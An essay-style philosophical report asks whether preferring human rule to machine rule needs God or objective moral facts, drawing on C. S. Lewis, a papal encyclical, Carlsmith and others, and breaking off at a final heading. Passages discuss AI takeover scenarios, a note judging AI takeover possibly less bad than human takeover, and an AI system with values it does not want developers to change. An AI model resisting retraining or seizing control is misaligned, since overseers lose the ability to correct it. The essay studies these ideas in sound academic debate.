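# Does preferring human rule to machine rule require God or objective moral facts?

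## The argument and the terms it uses

Philosophers and theologians have long argued about whether humans have a special worth and, if they do, where it comes from. Artificial intelligence has made the question practical, because some people who work on AI expect machines to outgrow human control, and some of them do not object. Jones (2025), in *God, Humanity and AI*, mentions Richard Sutton, a prominent computer scientist who is open to a "successor species" replacing humans, and asks, "If we reject imago Dei, why prioritise humans at all?" *Imago Dei*, the image of God, is the biblical teaching that God made humans in his own likeness, and believers have long based equal human dignity on it. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt states a secular form of the worry in order to reject it: if humans and AI are just two kinds of machine, and AI is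 the more powerful kind, what place in the world do humans deserve?

Questions like these hint at an argument without giving one. Written out in steps, the grounding argument (a convenient name for it) goes like this:

1. Human domination is preferable to machine domination only if human lives have a worth that does not depend on what humans happen to value.
2. Such worth exists only if there is a transcendent source of value. (Weaker version: only if moral realism is true.)
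3. There is no such source. (Weaker version: moral realism is false.)
4. So human domination is not preferable to machine domination.

A transcendent source of value is something beyond humans and nature, usually God, that gives humans their worth. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and people can hold it with or without believing in God. Human domination is human rule over machines and the future. Machine domination means that machines have the power to decide what happens to humans, whether or not they treat humans well. It can begin without an attack. In an interview with Robert Wilbin, the researcher David Duvenaud compares humanity's prospects with those of the English aristocracy, who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth the revolution created. He also compares them with those of kings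 who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads.

### Two directions

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find a false premise. If human domination were preferable, then by step 1 human lives would have an independent worth, and by step 2 that worth would have a transcendent source. According to step 3 there is no such source, so human domination is not preferable.

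The weaker version makes step 2 easier to believe, since the step no longer rules out secular theories of objective value. But the sceptic now has to refute all of those theories, not just do without God.

Step 4 is also a weaker claim than it may seem. It is consistent with the two kinds of rule being equally good, or with nothing ranking them at all. Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, does not follow from it. A sceptic who called machine rule *better* would have to explain where the worth of machines comes from, and the reasoning behind step 2 seems just as damaging to any such explanation.

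Steps 1, 2 and 3 and the claim that human domination is preferable cannot all be true, but logic alone does not determine which of the four to reject. A sceptic who is confident of step 3 gives up the preference for human rule. A theist who is more confident of the preference than of any argument against God rejects step 4, keeps steps 1 and 2, and concludes that the source exists.

When run in this second direction, the argument resembles the moral arguments for God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God* sets out one that starts from dignity. It says that human persons have a special intrinsic value, and that the only or best explanation is that a supremely good God created them in his image, so there is probably such a God. Two atheists, Friedrich Nietzsche and the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, also thought that objective morality would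 need God, and they rejected objective morality because they didn't believe in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats no moral argument as a proof, and suggests reading each as a statement of what someone must accept in order to reject its conclusion. That seems the right way to read the theist's use of the grounding argument as well. If steps 1 and 2 are true, it can show atheists what their view commits them to, but it can't show that atheism is false just because those commitments are hard to accept.

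"Preferable" could mean two things in this argument. If it means "better, regardless of what anyone values", step 1 is close to a tautology, and humans could accept step 4 and still resist machine rule for their own reasons. If it means "what humans have good reason to prefer", step 4 is alarming, but step 1 needs a defence, because people seem to have good reasons for many preferences, such as for their own children, that rest only on their attachments. The grounding argument matters only on the second meaning, and much of the dispute is about whether step 1 is true on that meaning.

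The first cases that test these steps are those of C. S. Lewis, Pope Leo XIV and Nicholas Wolterstorff. Next come a moral realist who would hand decisions to machines and Bernard Williams's alien rulers. The last cases are defenders of human values who don't appeal to moral facts, and the objection to being ruled by even a friendly machine.

### The claim that the source favours humans

Even if there is a source, it does not follow that human rule is preferable to machine rule. Steps 1 and 2 are both "only if" claims, so they give necessary conditions for the preference, not sufficient ones. The theist or realist also needs to claim that the source favours humans over machines.

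Believers can say that humans differ from machines because humans are made in God's image. This may not exclude every machine, because one common explanation of the teaching relies on personhood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, if God is the supreme good and also a person, then being a person is itself good, and humans have worth as persons made in God's image. A machine that was a person might share in that good. To exclude it, the theist has to say that no machine could be a person, or that God gave his image to humans alone.

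Secular realists have a harder time justifying a preference for human rule, since they usually rely on capacity accounts, which ground a being's worth in what it can do or feel, such as reasoning or suffering. Tomer Persico argues in Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us* that if dignity rests on intelligence or reason, a more intelligent system has a stronger claim to it. Granting equal worth to every being above some threshold of capacity avoids this ranking but does not exclude machines. Erik Wielenberg, who defends moral realism without God, holds that any being with certain reflective capacities necessarily has moral rights, which would include any machine with those capacities.

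Pointing out that machines may feel nothing does not obviously help either. The political philosopher John Rawls based the equal standing of citizens on two "moral powers", roughly a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of the good life. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that neither requires sentience, the capacity to feel. One might object that a sense of justice involves a desire to act justly and that only sentient beings have desires. The reply is that some reasonable accounts of desire require sentience and others do not, and a conception of justice meant for citizens who disagree about such things cannot depend on which account is correct. This conceptual argument shows only that a lack of feeling would not by itself disqualify a machine, not that any machine has the two powers.

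The realist could instead say that being human is what counts. Critics call this speciesism, by which they mean a prejudice that gives a being more weight because of its species. Persico repeats a story that Larry Page, a founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of speciesism for preferring a future in which humans survive. Persico thinks the charge works only against people who already accept that humans and machines both belong on a single scale of worth. That may be right, but someone who rejects the scale still has to explain why membership of a species matters.

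Having worth also does not imply a right to rule. Children have as much worth as adults, but nobody infers that children should govern. So even if some source gave humans a worth that no machine could have, one would still have to explain why beings with that worth should hold the deciding power as well as be treated well.

### Two senses of human domination

In the grounding argument, "human domination" means that humans as a group rule over machines and the future. In ordinary speech, the phrase can just as easily suggest some humans dominating others, which would make the comparison with machine rule very different.

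Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a self-described rough note from a research organisation, tentatively argues that it would be less bad for AI to seize the world than for one person or a small group to do so. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers can monitor an AI in training and try to reward only decent behaviour. Someone who would seize the world is also likely to be worse than the average person, and humans are more prone than machines to sadism and revenge. The note also gives serious reasons to doubt this conclusion. An AI that took over would be one whose training had at least partly failed, and nobody knows how widely the values of future systems might vary. Much of their training may also come from automated tasks that reward getting things done rather than kindness.

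However one judges that balance, it doesn't affect step 4. A person can think a human dictator worse than a machine and still prefer broadly shared human power to either. A writer who lists tyrants to show that machine rule would be no worse is no longer discussing shared human rule. Supporters of human rule can make a similar mistake when their case for "human control" of AI is really a case for control by the few people who own it.

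Forethought makes its comparison by human standards and does not ask what grounds them. If such a comparison can give people good reason to fear one ruler more than another, that already casts some doubt on step 1.

### One sentence, four readings

How plausible steps 1 and 2 look depends on what a moral claim is. Take the sentence "killing the last humans would be wrong".

For a theist, the sentence is true partly because of God, since the last humans bear his image or he forbids killing them. Robert Adams, whose version has been especially influential, identifies moral obligations with the commands of a good and loving God. An objection that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro* is that if God commands acts because they are right, their rightness does not come from the command, but otherwise his commands look arbitrary. Adams answers by separating the good from the obligatory. In his view, God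 is good by nature and his commands aim at the good, so they are not arbitrary, but a good act becomes a duty only because God commands it.

A secular moral realist also calls the sentence true, and thinks it would stay true without God and even if every human and every machine denied it. Dancy (2011) argues in *Moral realism* that people cannot make actions right by agreeing that they are, any more than they can make bombs safe that way. Some secular realists, including Wielenberg, think basic moral truths need no further explanation. Others identify moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about what satisfies certain desires. Both groups reject the strong form of step 2, and if the argument uses the weaker form, they reject step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a broader definition, which requires only that moral claims purport to report facts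 and that some of them are true. The grounding argument needs the narrower definition, because step 1 requires moral facts to be independent of what anyone thinks or wants.

Constructivism is the view that moral truths are fixed by what follows from the standpoint of a being that values things. On this view, the sentence is true if a ban on killing the last humans follows from that standpoint, and people can get it wrong, just as they can miss what follows from their other commitments. Constructivists disagree about whose standpoint counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes an ambitious argument that Christine Korsgaard takes from Kant. According to this argument, anyone who values anything treats their own rational choice as able to confer value, so they must value that capacity in themselves and, to be consistent, in everyone who has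 it. Korsgaard calls the capacity "humanity", but it belongs to all rational beings, so the argument would require a rational machine to respect humans and humans to respect the machine. Other constructivists, such as Sharon Street, think the answer depends on the values a particular valuer starts with, so the sentence could be true for humans but not for a machine with quite different values.

Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral claims are true independently of what valuers think or want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides it into three, and the example comes out differently in each:

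- Noncognitivists think the sentence expresses an attitude, something like horror at the killing, and is not in the business of being true or false.
- Error theorists think it tries to state a fact and fails, because nothing in the world has the property of wrongness. An atheist thinks the same of "God loves you".
- Non-objectivists think it can be true in the way that "this diamond is worth $1,000" is true. The price is a fact, and one can know it, but it depends on people in a way that the diamond's being carbon does not.

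Constructivism is often classed as a form of non-objectivism, though some of its defenders resist the label. This report treats it separately because it leaves more room for whole communities to be mistaken about what their values commit them to. None of the anti-realist readings makes the killing all right. An error theorist can be as determined as anyone to prevent it, but step 1 again raises the question of whether that determination can rest on a good reason. Organised humanism answers the strong form of step 2 more bluntly. The 2022 Amsterdam Declaration, which Humanist Perspectives' *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action* quotes, affirms the worth and dignity of the individual and describes morality as "needing no source outside of humanity". This denies step 2 without a theory to support the denial, since each of the secular positions above could claim the phrase.

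### What grounds worth, how anyone knows it, and what would move a machine

*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) separates several questions about ethics, including whether moral facts exist, how anyone could know them, and why moral judgments seem to motivate people. Arguments about machine rule tend to conflate these questions. For example, someone might say that without God, human life has no value, nobody could know its value, and a machine would have no reason to spare us, as if these were the same claim.

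The steps of the grounding argument concern only what makes human life valuable. Even if the realist answer is correct, people might not know what is valuable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, everyone could be wrong about facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Evolution makes the problem worse, because it shaped human values for survival and reproduction, and it would be a strange coincidence if those values also matched an independent moral truth. Some realists reply that the match is no accident because cooperation and social bonds really are valuable, and some theists reply that God guided the process. Theists can also separate the existence of moral facts from knowledge of them. Richard Swinburne thinks that the existence of moral facts does little to support belief in God, and that human awareness of them supports it rather more.

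Whether moral judgments motivate is a separate question. Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings at least some motivation not to do it. Externalists disagree, citing people so depressed, weak-willed or evil that they see what is right and are unmoved by it. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But if externalists are right, an AI could also know every moral truth and act on none of them. Calling only well-behaved systems "genuine moral agents" would exclude that possibility merely by definition.

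The usual reason for expecting such systems is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent could in theory pursue any goal, however trivial. His stock example is a machine that turns the whole Earth, including people, into paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that these scenarios are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Even if that criticism is right, it shows at most that an intelligent machine's values would not be arbitrary, and those values could still include no concern for humans.

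A machine does not need moral facts to behave well either, since developers might train one to protect human life even if no such facts existed. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, which does not require first identifying the true moral theory. A theist and an error theorist could work on that task together and still disagree about step 2.

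## C. S. Lewis on human rule without objective value

In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis (1944) wrote that people with an open mind about the foundations of morality, like that error theorist, should at least keep their mouths shut. Lewis was a literary scholar and Christian writer, best known for the Narnia stories, and the book began as three lectures during the Second World War. In the last lecture, he argued that if humans stop believing in objective value and then gain full control over human nature, they will end up ruled by something that has no reasons at all.

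The lectures start from a school textbook that discusses a tourist who called a waterfall sublime, and tells pupils he was only describing his own feelings. Lewis saw this as a small dose of subjectivism, his name for roughly what the previous section called anti-realism. He opposed it with the *Tao*, Chinese for "the Way", which he used to mean the doctrine that some attitudes really fit the world and others don't. Lewis himself, for example, did not enjoy the company of small children, and he counted that as a defect, much as a man might have to admit to being tone deaf.

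Lewis's idea of the Tao adds two claims to moral realism, and a moral realist can reject both. Lewis thought the Tao was a specific traditional morality, which he found in Confucius, the Stoics, the Hebrew Bible and many other places. He also thought nobody could keep part of it and reject the rest.

In the second lecture, Lewis answers critics of tradition who still want to keep some values, such as care for future generations. He argues that "this will preserve society" leads to "do this" only if society ought to be preserved, and that no fact can establish that it ought to be. Instinct can't establish it either, because instincts conflict and none has authority over the others. Lewis also doubted that people have an instinct to preserve the species at all. Many people who would resist machine rule would say that they want humanity to survive. Lewis would ask them why it should, and he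 thought the reason could come only from the Tao.

### From the aeroplane to the Conditioners

The third lecture is about people who accept all this and don't mind. They give up the idea of value and propose to remake humanity however they like. To show what that would involve, Lewis considers the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. A plane ticket doesn't make its buyer powerful, because the plane's owner could have refused to sell it. Planes also drop bombs, radio carries propaganda, and contraception lets the living decide who will be born. So what people call Man's power over nature is some people's power over others, with nature as the instrument. Lewis thinks this is true even when nobody abuses the power. Public ownership would change who held it, but a government would still hold it over a people.

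This inference is a little hasty. In *On the Abolition of Man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that selling people flights is very different from bombing them, and that one person can gain power without another losing it. He still accepts the basic point that new tools often give some humans new ways to dominate others.

Lewis then extends the argument across generations. Each generation shapes its successors and throws off some of what its predecessors left. If the power to shape people keeps growing, one generation will be able to make its descendants whatever it pleases. Those descendants may have wonderful machines, but they will be weaker, because that generation will already have decided how they use them. Even within that generation, a few hundred people will decide for billions.

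He calls these people the Conditioners. Their tools are eugenics, treatment before birth, and education and propaganda based on a perfect psychology. Earlier thinkers such as Locke also had plans for children, but mothers and children were too obstinate for those plans to work, whereas the Conditioners' plans will work. Lewis cared more that the older teachers believed they were bound by the values they taught, while the Conditioners regard conscience as a product and are deciding which kind to make.

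Lewis argues that duty can't guide the Conditioners' decisions, because one of those decisions is whether people should go on feeling duty at all. An idea of the good can't guide them either, since they know how to produce a dozen such ideas and are choosing among them. They might give people what most people like, such as food, sex, art and a long life. Lewis replies that people don't all like the same things, and that even if they did, the Conditioners would need some motive for working so hard to provide them. Once they have rejected every claim that something is good, they can act only on desires that never depended on such a claim, such as the urge to scratch an itch.

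Lewis traces the Conditioners' "I want" to heredity, digestion, the weather and the association of ideas. These are natural causes, so nature rules the Conditioners and, through them, everyone else. He does not assume that the Conditioners are wicked. He suspects that they would come to hate the people they had conditioned, but he calls this a conjecture and allows that their kinder impulses might win, though only by luck.

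### Rule without reasons

If Lewis is right, then without objective value even human rulers would have no reasons for dominating others. A machine's goals would come from its training and the Conditioners' goals from their genes and digestion, and neither could offer their subjects a justification.

The lectures don't compare humans with machines. Lewis comes nearest to the sceptic's conclusion in a remark about nations in *The Poison of Subjectivism* (1967), which first appeared in a periodical in the summer of 1943, according to *Francis Gardom revisits a classic* (2017). Unless some objective standard applies to all nations, he writes, the Germans are just as qualified to invent an ideology as his own side is. Replacing the Germans with machines gives a claim very close to step 4.

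Lewis's argument also casts doubt on the distinction between rule by humans as a group and rule by some humans over others. He thought that people who share the Tao can speak of humanity governing itself, in the way that a person has self-control. Without the Tao, he thought, "Man" is only an abstraction, and in reality a few people rule the rest. To answer him, an anti-realist who favours shared human rule has to explain what the humans share.

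Lewis's argument does not require God. He says that he is "not here attempting any indirect argument for Theism", and he leaves open whether the Tao has a supernatural origin. Some of the authorities he cites would not help a theist, such as Indian teachers who held that even the gods obey the moral order. *After Humanity*, a guide to the book, also reads its argument as purely philosophical. Lewis did argue from morality to God elsewhere. Salvo's *Make Your Own Morality?* notes that in *Mere Christianity* he presents a personal God as the best explanation of moral truths. In *The Poison of Subjectivism* he says that God neither obeys the moral law nor creates it, because God is goodness itself. But an atheist who believes in objective value, like Wielenberg, can accept everything in the lecture on the Conditioners, so Lewis's case supports only the weaker version of step 2.

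The weaker version was never very controversial, though, because moral realists believe in something like a worth that doesn't depend on what humans value. The lecture gives more support to step 1, because it offers a reason to think that people need some such independent value before they can have good grounds for preferring one ruler to another.

Lewis says in the second lecture that, if reason deals only in facts, refusing to sacrifice oneself is neither more nor less rational than agreeing to. The same would hold for preferring human rule. A sceptic who uses this reason to argue that nothing can justify the preference would also have to accept that nothing can justify giving it up, so people who have it may as well keep it.

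### Is choosing by one's own values choosing by impulse?

Carlsmith, whose best guess is that anti-realism is true, objects that showing that something terrible follows if there is no objective value gives nobody a reason to believe in it. If its absence makes rulers tyrants, pretending that it exists won't free their subjects. This is a fair response to the end of the third lecture, which calls a "dogmatic belief in objective value" necessary for any rule that isn't tyranny. But Lewis had seen the problem, and he opens the second lecture by conceding that the true doctrine might kill those who accept it. The objection also does not affect the grounding argument, whose defenders need only the claim that the terrible consequence follows if there is no objective value, and may be content with that consequence.

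So Carlsmith can answer both the sceptic and Lewis only if the conditional is false, and he argues that it is. Lewis tends to write as if people who think values are part of nature must see trees as timber and other people as raw material. Yet some of those people are vegetarians, and some devote themselves to protecting trees. Lewis's explanation is that old values can survive for a while in people who no longer have any right to them, but "only by confusion".

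Carlsmith denies that there is any confusion. People who could rewrite their own hearts might ask whether to stop loving joy and start loving suffering. They would say no, because the change would lead them to create a world full of suffering, which they don't want. Lewis would object that they can't use their love of joy to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith answers that they have to, since nobody can judge anything except with the values they have. They can still act on a value now even if they could change it later, just as people who agreed to call cats "dogs" from tomorrow could still talk sensibly about dogs today.

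Lewis can't easily call this circular, because by his own account only someone inside the Tao can criticise or extend it, and anyone who demands a justification from outside will destroy all values, including their own. So believers in objective value also judge values by values they already hold. They add that these values match a real standard, which may be true, but they have to choose in the same way as everyone else. Gabriel similarly argues that, in practice, developers can align an AI system only with somebody's beliefs about value, not with value itself. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that moral realism doesn't identify the correct moral facts, and that realist theories disagree radically about them. A Conditioner who believed in the Tao would be acting on convictions that also had causes, and some of those convictions might be false.

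Lewis says that people who stand outside all value judgements can rank their impulses only by how strong those impulses feel. In an earlier reply, *The Invention of Man*, Jordan (2008) argues that how strong an impulse feels depends on motives the person already has, so nobody who is weighing impulses stands outside all value. He imagines a man who loves chocolate and wishes he didn't. The man could think about why he likes it, what part it has played in his life and what it is likely to do to him, and then decide whether to remove the desire on the basis of those thoughts rather than a craving.

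The exercise doesn't guarantee a good decision either. A cruel man could go through it and decide to stay cruel, and Jordan admits that some people might use the technology to become less compassionate. Jordan also deliberately leaves out the Conditioners. His reply is about people who change themselves, but Lewis was mainly worried about people who change others.

### Two parents and a child

Most people who change others are parents. Suppose a couple don't believe in objective value and want their daughter to be kind. One evening she snatches a toy from her brother. Both parents are exhausted, and at that moment they want quiet more than anything else. They make her give the toy back anyway and put up with ten minutes of screaming.

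If people without objective value could only follow their strongest impulse, the couple would have let her keep the toy. Instead, they acted on a settled concern for her brother and for the sort of person she will become. They could explain that concern to a friend, and they would have been ashamed to give in.

Lewis could reply that the parents' settled concern is just a larger impulse, with its own causes in heredity and upbringing. Whether that is true depends on what "impulse" means. If it means any motive without the backing of objective value, the parents act on impulse by definition, but nothing follows about how they will treat their daughter. If it means something like an itch, their concern isn't one. Lewis needs the broad meaning to show that all the Conditioners' motives are impulses, and the narrow one to make rule by impulse sound like rule by digestion and the weather. So the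 inference fails for the parents. They have reasons in the ordinary sense of considerations that guide them and that they can explain and reconsider, although these are not reasons for somebody who cares about nothing they care about. If such reasons are enough for a preference to count as a good one, step 1 is false.

Lewis also accuses rulers who reject objective value of conditioning people rather than handing on values to them. He compares such rulers to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about, and contrasts them with a Roman father, who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country and believes it. Carlsmith observes that Lewis's principles also group every anti-realist parent, teacher, artist and friend with the poultry-keeper, since all of them affect what other people care about.

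The couple don't fit Lewis's comparison to a poultry-keeper well. They try to be kind themselves, they want their daughter to be kind for her own sake as well as other people's, and they could tell her the whole story when she is fifteen. A father who firmly believed in objective value, on the other hand, might send his son to the front to improve the family's standing. The poultry-keeper does wrong mostly by using the birds without their knowledge, and a parent can do that to a child with any theory of ethics or none.

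Carlsmith doesn't think this settles everything, and he is right. He considers the idea that anti-realists should influence others only in ways those others would endorse from their own point of view, but young children don't have a settled point of view to consult. Left alone, the daughter might have come to admire Ayn Rand, the novelist who made a virtue of selfishness, and to despise the lessons in sharing. Carlsmith suspects that there is no fact about what such a child is "at heart". Her parents have to form her to some extent, and on their own view they have only human concerns to guide them in deciding how.

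A realist parent seems better off here. If the daughter asks at fifteen why she should be kind when she doesn't feel like it, the couple can appeal only to other things she cares about and to what they and most people care about. A realist can add that kindness is right whether or not she feels like it. She may not believe this, but if it is true, the realist was teaching her something true, and the couple can't quite say the same of their own efforts. Carlsmith concedes that anti-realists have no obvious account of how moral instruction differs from propaganda when two people disagree about what matters most.

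### Shaping later minds

The daughter is protected by the limits of her parents' power. She has a brother, teachers, friends and a will of her own, and she can grow up to reject what her parents taught her. The Conditioners' subjects can't do that. This part of Lewis's worry does not depend on the Tao. It applies just as much to Conditioners who believe in objective value, because a sincere believer with a perfect technique and one false conviction would make the error permanent. The worry resembles the republican complaint, discussed later, that domination consists in the power to interfere at will.

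Carlsmith takes the worry seriously because he thinks advanced AI could put some people now alive in roughly the Conditioners' position. Even if everyone alive had a vote, they would be few compared with the later beings whose values they would settle. But he denies that such influence must be tyranny. Suppose somebody can create either Alice, who cares only about making paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and will be glad to exist, and picks Bob because of what Bob will do. Carlsmith argues that Bob is not a slave, because nobody has threatened him or tampered with his brain, and he reasons and chooses for himself, even though his creator could predict the result. If Alice already existed, breaking into her house at night and rewriting her brain would be very different.

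That distinction is of limited help, because Lewis's pupils already existed when their teachers began to shape them, and so do most of the people whom anyone influences. It also does not clearly cover AI, because developers adjust the same system repeatedly rather than creating a finished Bob all at once. Carlsmith thinks that at some point the system may have values of its own that it doesn't want them to change. If such a system has moral status, further training could be something like brainwashing. Bob's gladness doesn't prove much either, since his creator chose that too. Carlsmith mentions, for example, a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself.

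He thinks anti-realists can still distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of influencing people's values. It matters whether people agree to the influence, understand it and are free to walk away. The method matters too. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. Realists need the same limits, because having the true values would not entitle anyone to impose them by force.

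Carlsmith argues that leaving later minds alone wouldn't avoid the problem, because their values would then be shaped by blind natural processes and by whoever is less scrupulous. He would rather that nobody used such power until civilisation is much wiser, and that nobody used it in a hurry. An anti-realist can accept all of this and still prefer human rule to machine rule, but only a kind of human rule under which later people could still reject what earlier people wanted for them. Rule by a few humans with the Conditioners' powers would fail that test as surely as rule by a machine would.

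## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and a secular reply

Lewis left open whether objective value comes from God, but Leo XIV (2026) does not. The first sentence of his *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") traces the grandeur of humanity to God, who created it. The work is an encyclical, a letter in which a pope sets out the Church's teaching, about how to protect the human person in an age of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which began the Church's modern teaching on society and the economy.

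The encyclical's chapter on foundations starts with the human person as the image of the Triune God (in Christian belief, one God who is three persons, the Father, Son and Holy Spirit), then moves to the equal dignity of all human beings, and then to human rights. This is the traditional Catholic order of explanation. People have rights because they have dignity, and they have it equally because God made every one of them in his image, however clever or useful they are. On this account, people would have no less dignity even if a machine outperformed them at everything.

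Some of the encyclical requires faith. Leo quotes the Second Vatican Council's claim that the mystery of humanity becomes clear only in Christ, and he frames the choice about AI with two stories from the Bible. The builders of Babel wanted a tower that reached heaven and a name for themselves, and they left God out of the plan. Nehemiah prayed, then gave each family in Jerusalem its own stretch of the ruined wall to rebuild. An atheist can learn from these stories that shared work is better than a grand scheme driven by pride, but Leo also thinks that leaving God out was part of what went wrong at Babel.

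Leo also wants to talk with people who don't share his faith, and he offers them a different argument. According to the National Catholic Register's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his case against transhumanism and posthumanism, in sections 115 to 118, doesn't begin with the image of God. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, while radical posthumanists look forward to merging humans with machines and to a new stage of evolution. Leo objects that people now treat illness, old age and vulnerability mainly as defects to correct, when humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". He concludes that only grace lets people truly rise above human nature, but readers can accept his point about limits without believing in grace. Chris Olah, an atheist and a founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch and welcomed critics from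 outside the industry.

The argument from limits works well against somebody who thinks a life without weakness would obviously be better. A man who nurses his wife through a long illness, for example, may learn patience he would never have learned otherwise. But the argument assumes that human flourishing matters. A successionist could agree that humans live best within their limits and still want beings without those limits to replace them. Leo has to rely on the image of God to answer that view, so the part of his case that bears most directly on the grounding argument requires faith.

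Leo's worries about power don't depend on God or objective moral facts. He observes that private companies, often with more resources than governments, now drive innovation, and he repeats Pope Francis's warning that knowledge and money give some people dominance over everyone else. C. S. Lewis made much the same point about aeroplanes and radios.

A humanist rewrote the whole encyclical, replacing every theological claim that something else depended on. Humanist Perspectives' *Magnificent Humanity* (2026) describes the exercise and concludes that the encyclical's strongest arguments don't need God. Its author wrote it with help from the AI system Claude. The conclusion seems right for the arguments about surveillance, workers and accountable government. But the rewrite also keeps the principle that technology must serve persons and not the reverse, and bases it on shared human reason and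 solidarity. Someone who doubts that humans should come first will ask why solidarity should stop at humans, and removing God from the text doesn't answer that question.

If human worth depends on a higher being, a sceptic might wonder whether a powerful enough machine could fill that role. A founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers, told a New York Times reporter that AI "displaces God". In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick asks the *Euthyphro* question about AI. Believers can answer the question about God by saying, as Lewis did, that God is goodness itself. That answer doesn't work for AI, because we can easily imagine an AI choosing something bad, and its choice wouldn't make the thing good. So Leo's view doesn't support obeying a machine on the grounds that it is superior.

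### Harper on the shrinking ground

Tyler Austin Harper, who describes himself as a not especially observant Presbyterian, thinks Christian critics have captured his unease about AI better than secular ones. In The Atlantic's *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* (2026), he writes that he keeps reaching for the word "sin" when companies market digital girlfriends to the heartsick and robot companions to the lonely. Secular critics mostly talk about measurable harms, such as pollution, biased algorithms and lost jobs. Harper agrees that these are pressing, but argues that even without them, AI would still unsettle beliefs about human dignity, and some leaders in Silicon Valley would still be trying to build a digital successor species.

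Harper argues that people need a positive idea of what humanity is in order to defend it against a successor. Many settle for what Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University, calls "remainder humanism". As he explained to the interviewer Robin Manley, people concede that machines can do something, then insist that humans do it "better or more truly". People who define humans by what machines can't yet do will have less to defend after each new model. Fluent language, for example, used to seem safely human. When ChatGPT produced it, Weatherby says, the linguist Emily Bender retreated to the claim that the essence of language is the speaker's intent, and Noam Chomsky maintained that language is really cognition and not words.

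Worth that comes from a transcendent source would not shrink in this way. Harper writes that ChatGPT, however impressive it becomes, was not made in the image of God. He concludes that a secular humanism without equally deep reasoning may not adequately defend human dignity.

The first half of this is correct, but a ground that no machine could ever take away helps only if it exists. Religious defences have also shrunk. The critic Alan Jacobs, on his blog ayjay, compares Weatherby's complaint with Dietrich Bonhoeffer's phrase "the God of the gaps", which describes a God who has a place only where human knowledge fails. Schneider, in *Humanity without superiority*, gives the example of English country parsons who wrote popular books treating the intricacy of nature as proof of God's handiwork. When Darwin explained the intricacy differently, many readers lost their faith. Appeals to the image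 of God avoid this problem only if believers don't identify that image with reason, language or anything else that a machine might acquire.

Weatherby's own remedy is a better theory of language, which has nothing to do with God. He complains that critics who start from a sharp distinction between humans and machines never examine the machines properly. Harper accepts Weatherby's diagnosis but then draws a sharp distinction himself, although his at least doesn't depend on what machines can do with language.

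Harper thinks people must accept that humans have "some kind of universal nature or essence" that needs protecting, but he does not ask them to convert. His claim is much weaker than the strong form of step 2, because an atheist can believe in human nature. However, it is hard to say what that nature is. If it is a set of abilities, the basis for preferring human rule again shrinks as machines acquire them. Defining it as membership of a biological species avoids this problem, since no machine can take that away, but renews the charge of speciesism.

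### Harcourt's third option

Harcourt replied to the encyclical on 12 June 2026. He approves of much of it, including what Leo says about work and about who is liable when AI goes wrong. He has reservations about Leo's call for a shared ethical code for AI, because people can reach a consensus on something bad or trivial. His main disagreement is about foundations. He fears that readers who can't accept Catholic doctrine will think they must accept the view that humans are machines, which he traces to Hobbes and Descartes. He argues that these aren't the only choices, and says it would be a sad state of affairs if they were.

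Harcourt begins by questioning whether the machines are intelligent at all. He says Bostrom's paperclip-maker would be "super stupid", like a recovering alcoholic who shows great ingenuity in escaping from rehab to buy a drink. It would have what Aristotle called cleverness, without the judgement to see what is worth doing. On its own, this argument would be remainder humanism, because a later system might have judgement too. Harcourt anticipates this objection and replies that even if silicon could hold every kind of intelligence, humans matter to one another in ways unrelated to their cognitive powers. He argues that a person's dementia is a tragedy rather than a technical failure, and that a dead human being is a powerful presence in a room, while a robot that has stopped working is rubbish.

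Other examples come from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who calls such things "modes of response". People give each other names that tie them to ancestors and groups, they treat dead bodies with solemnity, and it doesn't occur to them to see one another as food. According to Harcourt, these responses are mostly habitual, and people read them in one another's faces and bodies without putting them into words. This makes the responses easy to overlook and leaves people open to ideologies that deny them, so he welcomes the encyclical. But he thinks none of the responses assumes any theology. He writes that "our specialness to one another comes first", and he sees ethical theories and religions, including the belief that God made humans in his image, as attempts to give a more definite shape to what people already know. Some of these attempts may be correct, but he doesn't argue for or against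 any of them.

"First" could mean earlier in people's understanding or more fundamental. Harcourt shows that people recognise each other's importance before they have a theory of it, and Leo could agree, since a believer can hold that God made people able to see it. This doesn't settle whether the importance itself depends on God. Harcourt compares people who overlook their own responses with people who thrive on fresh air without knowing its chemical formula. But air still has a chemical composition, which explains why people thrive on it, and a believer will say that God explains human worth in roughly the same way. To answer, Harcourt needs the stronger claim, which Diamond makes, that the responses need no further basis.

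### Not eating people

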